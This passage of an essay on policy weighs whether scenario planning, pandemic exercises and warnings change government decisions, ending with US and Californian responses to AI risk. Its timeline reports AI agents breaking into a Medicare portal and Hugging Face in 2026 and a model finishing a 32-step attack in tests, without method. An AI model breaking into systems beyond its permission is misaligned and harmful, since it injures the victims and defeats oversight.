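An experiment can include a comparison group, which a national programme lacks, but only to test smaller effects, such as whether using scenarios changes how people judge a plan.

Philip Tetlock, who later proposed attaching forecasts to scenarios, found that scenarios can distort judgement. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts to imagine different ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Econlib (2006) reports that their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% afterwards, because each imagined outcome had come to seem more likely.

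The effect was strongest among open-minded experts judging their own subject, although they were usually the better forecasters. Experts who relied on one big theory were quicker to dismiss odd possibilities, which made them less susceptible to the effect.

An error of this size could change a decision. Suppose someone gives three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a workshop inflates them in proportion to 79%, 47% and 32%, for a total of 158%. A minister who should act only if the second outcome is more than 40% likely would then act wrongly. A simple remedy is to ask for all the probabilities together and scale them back if they don't add up to 100%.

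Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, got a more encouraging result from 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and people who spend longer thinking about a choice may just feel better about it.

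*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes an experiment with a business game that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had worked before. Imagining several futures helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in the new strategy, though the benefit depended on how well they had been doing. This seems relevant to a ministry that keeps regulating by training compute after the measure has stopped working, although a ministry, unlike a player, would need parliament's approval to change strategy.

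The closest experiments to government planning come from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran day-long workshops at three American transport bodies, which had invited experts to advise on real investments for the next 30 years. The experts answered the same questions before and after using the scenarios:

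| Host | What the experts judged | Judgments | Change after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgments changed |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% changed; average confidence stayed at 81% |
| Federal transport agency | How to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

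The 55% figure overstates the effect because it includes people who gave the same advice with a little more or less confidence. At the state department, support for the investments fell only from 80% to 73%. There was also no control group, and some people would have changed their answers after a day's discussion without any scenarios.

The shift towards flexible options is more interesting, since Collingridge recommended such options for technologies with unknown effects. However, the 351 judgments came from only 27 experts, so a few who changed all their judgments could account for much of the shift.

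Phadnis and colleagues also assigned each expert to one scenario at random before showing them the rest. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable to it 63% of the time, against 47% for all changed judgments. The test is partly circular, because the same people had voted on what was useful, but it suggests that whoever picks the scenario has some influence over the advice. Experts who had been completely sure beforehand changed only about 36% of their judgments, while the others changed roughly three-quarters. A minister with firm views on AI would probably also be less likely to change their mind.

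These experiments show that people can learn from scenarios within a day. None of them tested whether a government then spent its money differently.

### Two pandemic exercises

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 detailed lessons. A government table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches each lesson to later planning work. However, according to the Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), 14 of the 22 were still incomplete in June 2020, several months into a real pandemic. Scotland had done better, with 8 incomplete when Covid-19 arrived.

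The inquiry identified several causes. Officials had paused much of the work so that they could prepare for leaving the EU without a deal, under a plan called Operation Yellowhammer. The inquiry doubted that this was decisive, because the work was going to miss its deadline anyway. The Welsh government was waiting for the UK government to update the national pandemic strategy, which never happened. Staff left and took their knowledge with them. Officials wrote long documents instead of building anything, and kept most exercise results from the public, so few outsiders could complain.

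Cygnus did have a decision effect, though it was delayed by more than three years. Officials had drafted a pandemic bill, and in March 2020 it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which parliament passed within a week.

Completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have fully prepared Britain for Covid-19. The exercise simulated an influenza pandemic, and one of the unfinished tasks was to update a flu strategy that the government largely abandoned once Covid-19 struck. The inquiry's conclusion that Britain could have been far better prepared refers to all the country's past exercises, in which testing, contact tracing and border controls had come up repeatedly.

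Yellowhammer helped the government respond to the pandemic, although it was not designed for one. It had led the government to stockpile medicines, study its supply chains and recruit about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom could move to the pandemic response.

The US health department ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Players couldn't tell which federal agency was in charge, and states struggled to get masks and other equipment. The draft report was ready in October, about three months before doctors found the first American case of Covid-19.

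Lack of time explains more of the inaction here than in Britain, since no government could have rebuilt its mask supply in three months. The White House later cited a presidential order on flu vaccines, signed in September 2019, as a response to the exercise. That may have been a justification effect, because the exercise had ended only weeks before the signing and officials had probably been drafting the order already. The order also did nothing about masks or confusion over who was in charge.

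The Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises are famous because a pandemic followed. Governments also run exercises for many disasters that never happen, and few people check whether governments acted on the lessons. A fair estimate of how often exercises change policy would have to include those exercises too.

The Covid-19 Inquiry has made it easier to estimate the effect of exercises on policy. It recommended that each government in the UK publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan stating who will do what within six months. Officials could apply this to AI exercises straight away, withholding only what national security requires. The inquiry also recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government held one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, but only after a pandemic and a public inquiry.

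### When officials heed a warning

*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, compares how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the OSCE, a European security organisation, responded to warnings before the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The book focuses on persuasion rather than the common explanation that leaders lacked the will to act. It examines three factors: who gave the warning, what it contained, and what the recipients already believed and feared.

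In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, reported that an informant had been ordered to register Tutsi, probably for extermination. Dallaire planned to seize hidden weapons, but UN headquarters told him not to. His message was specific and its source was credible, but officials received it a few months after 18 American soldiers had died in Somalia, and they feared another failed operation. Someone who understood that fear might have asked for something smaller first.

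The study covers only four conflicts, all of which happened, so it leaves out any warning that prevented a war. This makes it more useful for explaining why warnings fail than for estimating how often they do.

In 2026, AI companies warned the US government about weaknesses in widely used encryption. Their warning had most of the features that help foresight change policy. The companies had found the flaws themselves and depended on the same encryption, so officials had reason to believe them. The remedy was also clear, because replacement standards already existed. NIST, the federal standards institute, had begun looking for them in 2016 because it was concerned that quantum computers might one day break the old ones, and it published the first in 2024.

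That decade of work is one of the strongest examples of anticipatory governance relevant to AI, although NIST was preparing for a different threat. Without the new standards, officials could still have believed the warning in December 2026, but they would have had much less to recommend. There is no equivalent remedy for losing control of AI, so even an official who believes a warning about it may not know what to do next.

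### British scenarios and *AI 2027*

The UK Government Office for Science describes its AI scenarios as widely used across government. This claim has some support, since AISI and the science ministry helped rewrite the scenarios and the health department adapted three. Those are good signs of a learning effect. To show a decision effect, the office would have to name a policy that a department dropped, delayed or redesigned after testing it against the scenarios.

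Dates can rule out some claims that foresight changed policy. Britain announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in April 2023, months before the Government Office for Science finished its scenarios for that year's summit, so the scenarios can't have prompted it. They could have influenced what the institute later chose to test, and comparing the taskforce's research plans from before the summit with the institute's later ones might show whether they did.

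JD Vance, the US vice president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked about pausing AI development if it became dangerous, Vance worried that China might not pause too.

No known decision followed from Vance's reading of *AI 2027*. He had already argued against heavy AI regulation in a speech in Paris that February, so the story may have had little effect on his views. Phadnis and colleagues' result about confident experts would suggest the same. To show that *AI 2027* influenced policy and was not just widely read, someone would need to find a decision that Vance or his staff changed after reading it.

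### From the 2024 proposal to the Super Intelligence Force

California is the clearest case of foresight changing an AI law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended, among other things, that the state collect reports of AI incidents. Legislators then amended another bill, SB 53, to follow the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, about nine months before OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, so the AI breakouts of 2026 can't have prompted it.

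The vetoed bill had already required companies to report safety incidents, so the experts didn't originate the idea. They may have mattered more by making it acceptable to the governor who had refused it. The law defined incidents so narrowly that none of the best-known breakouts of 2026 clearly qualified. Foresight led to a reporting law before those breakouts happened, but legislators had anticipated a different kind of incident.

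The federal story is harder to read:

| Date | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers propose a clearinghouse for warnings from AI companies | The idea was available |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on reporting test results | The idea was not enough by itself |
| April 2026 | A model completes a 32-step attack in AISI's tests | A measured warning, before any disaster |
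| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for testing new models | Washington was moving before the July break-in |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A real incident with a named victim |
| October 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force starts on an early-warning system | The response came within three months |

The argument for a reporting system changed little between January 2025 and October 2026, but over that period AI became much better at hacking, and AI agents broke into real systems. Those changes explain the timing of the Force much better than the proposal does.

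The incidents can't explain everything, because the order for a testing framework came in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The April test results are a more likely cause. If they did prompt the order, an indicator worked roughly as its designers hoped, because a government acted on it before anyone suffered serious harm. But the White House had other reasons to take an interest in frontier AI that spring, including competition with China, and many other things could have influenced the order in the two months after the results.

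The proposal might still have shaped what the Force is building. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that policy ideas can circulate for years until a crisis or an election opens a "window", and that officials then turn to whatever proposals are ready. Hungary's experience with text that was available at the right moment fits this pattern, as does Britain's pandemic bill.

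The resemblance so far is only general. In both designs, companies warn a government body early and officials try to reduce the legal risk of reporting. But the proposal relied on a legal duty to report AI capabilities, whereas the Force's system has no statute behind it and centres on incidents such as breaches. Anyone designing an early-warning system would probably send the warnings to government, so that shared feature is weak evidence of where the design came from.

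A feature that the Force shares with the proposal is stronger evidence of influence if few other designs include it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the Force's staff drew on the proposal. A government recipient would appear in perhaps 95% of designs based on it and 80% of other designs, so finding one raises the probability only to 34%. The proposal's separate working groups for each type of threat are more distinctive. If half of the designs based on the proposal would copy them, and only 5% of other designs would include them, finding them would raise the probability from 30% to 81%, and their absence would lower it to 18%.

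Other proposals and models were also available. Executives at AI companies were reportedly working out in private which laws they wanted after a catastrophe, and federal agencies have long collected reports about ordinary cyberattacks. If the finished system looks more like what the executives wanted or what the agencies already do than what researchers proposed in 2024, the researchers will have been right about the need but will not have influenced the response.

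For now, events and measured AI capabilities best explain why the US government acted. Nobody has shown that the clearinghouse proposal influenced its actions.

### Evidence that would settle it

Outsiders will be able to compare the Force's design for its early-warning system with the proposal. Similar wording or an unusual shared feature would be strong evidence of influence, and dated drafts would be better evidence still. If an official had written a plan for such a system in the spring of 2026, the July break-in may only have helped get an existing plan adopted. If the first draft dates from August and cites nothing from before the summer, earlier foresight influenced the design only indirectly, if at all.

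Staff could also explain which options they rejected and why. Their accounts would need checking against emails and meeting records, since people tend to remember their decisions as better reasoned than they were. An official may also prefer to attribute a decision to a thoughtful proposal rather than to a week of alarming news.

Other governments provide a partial comparison because they were prepared to different degrees when they learned of the same incidents. The EU already had rules on serious incidents, California had SB 53, and Australia was still considering an AI safety law. If governments with earlier proposals respond faster or define reportable incidents better, that would be evidence that preparation matters. But Australia was also a victim and may move quickly for that reason alone.

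A government can collect much better evidence if it starts before a foresight exercise. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how foresight is supposed to produce change. A minister's office could record which option the minister favours and how firmly, run the scenarios, and then record the decision and what had happened to the money a year later. If the minister switched from a ban to testing and gave a reason that first came up in the exercise, that would be fairly good evidence that the exercise changed the decision.

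Officials could test whether foresight exercises change local policy by offering an AI cyberattack exercise to 150 of 300 councils, chosen at random, and checking a year later how many in each group had arranged backups for essential services. If 45% of the invited councils and 30% of the others had done so, the difference would be nearly three times its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance. With only 20 councils in each group, the same difference would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The 150 uninvited councils could have the exercise the following year.
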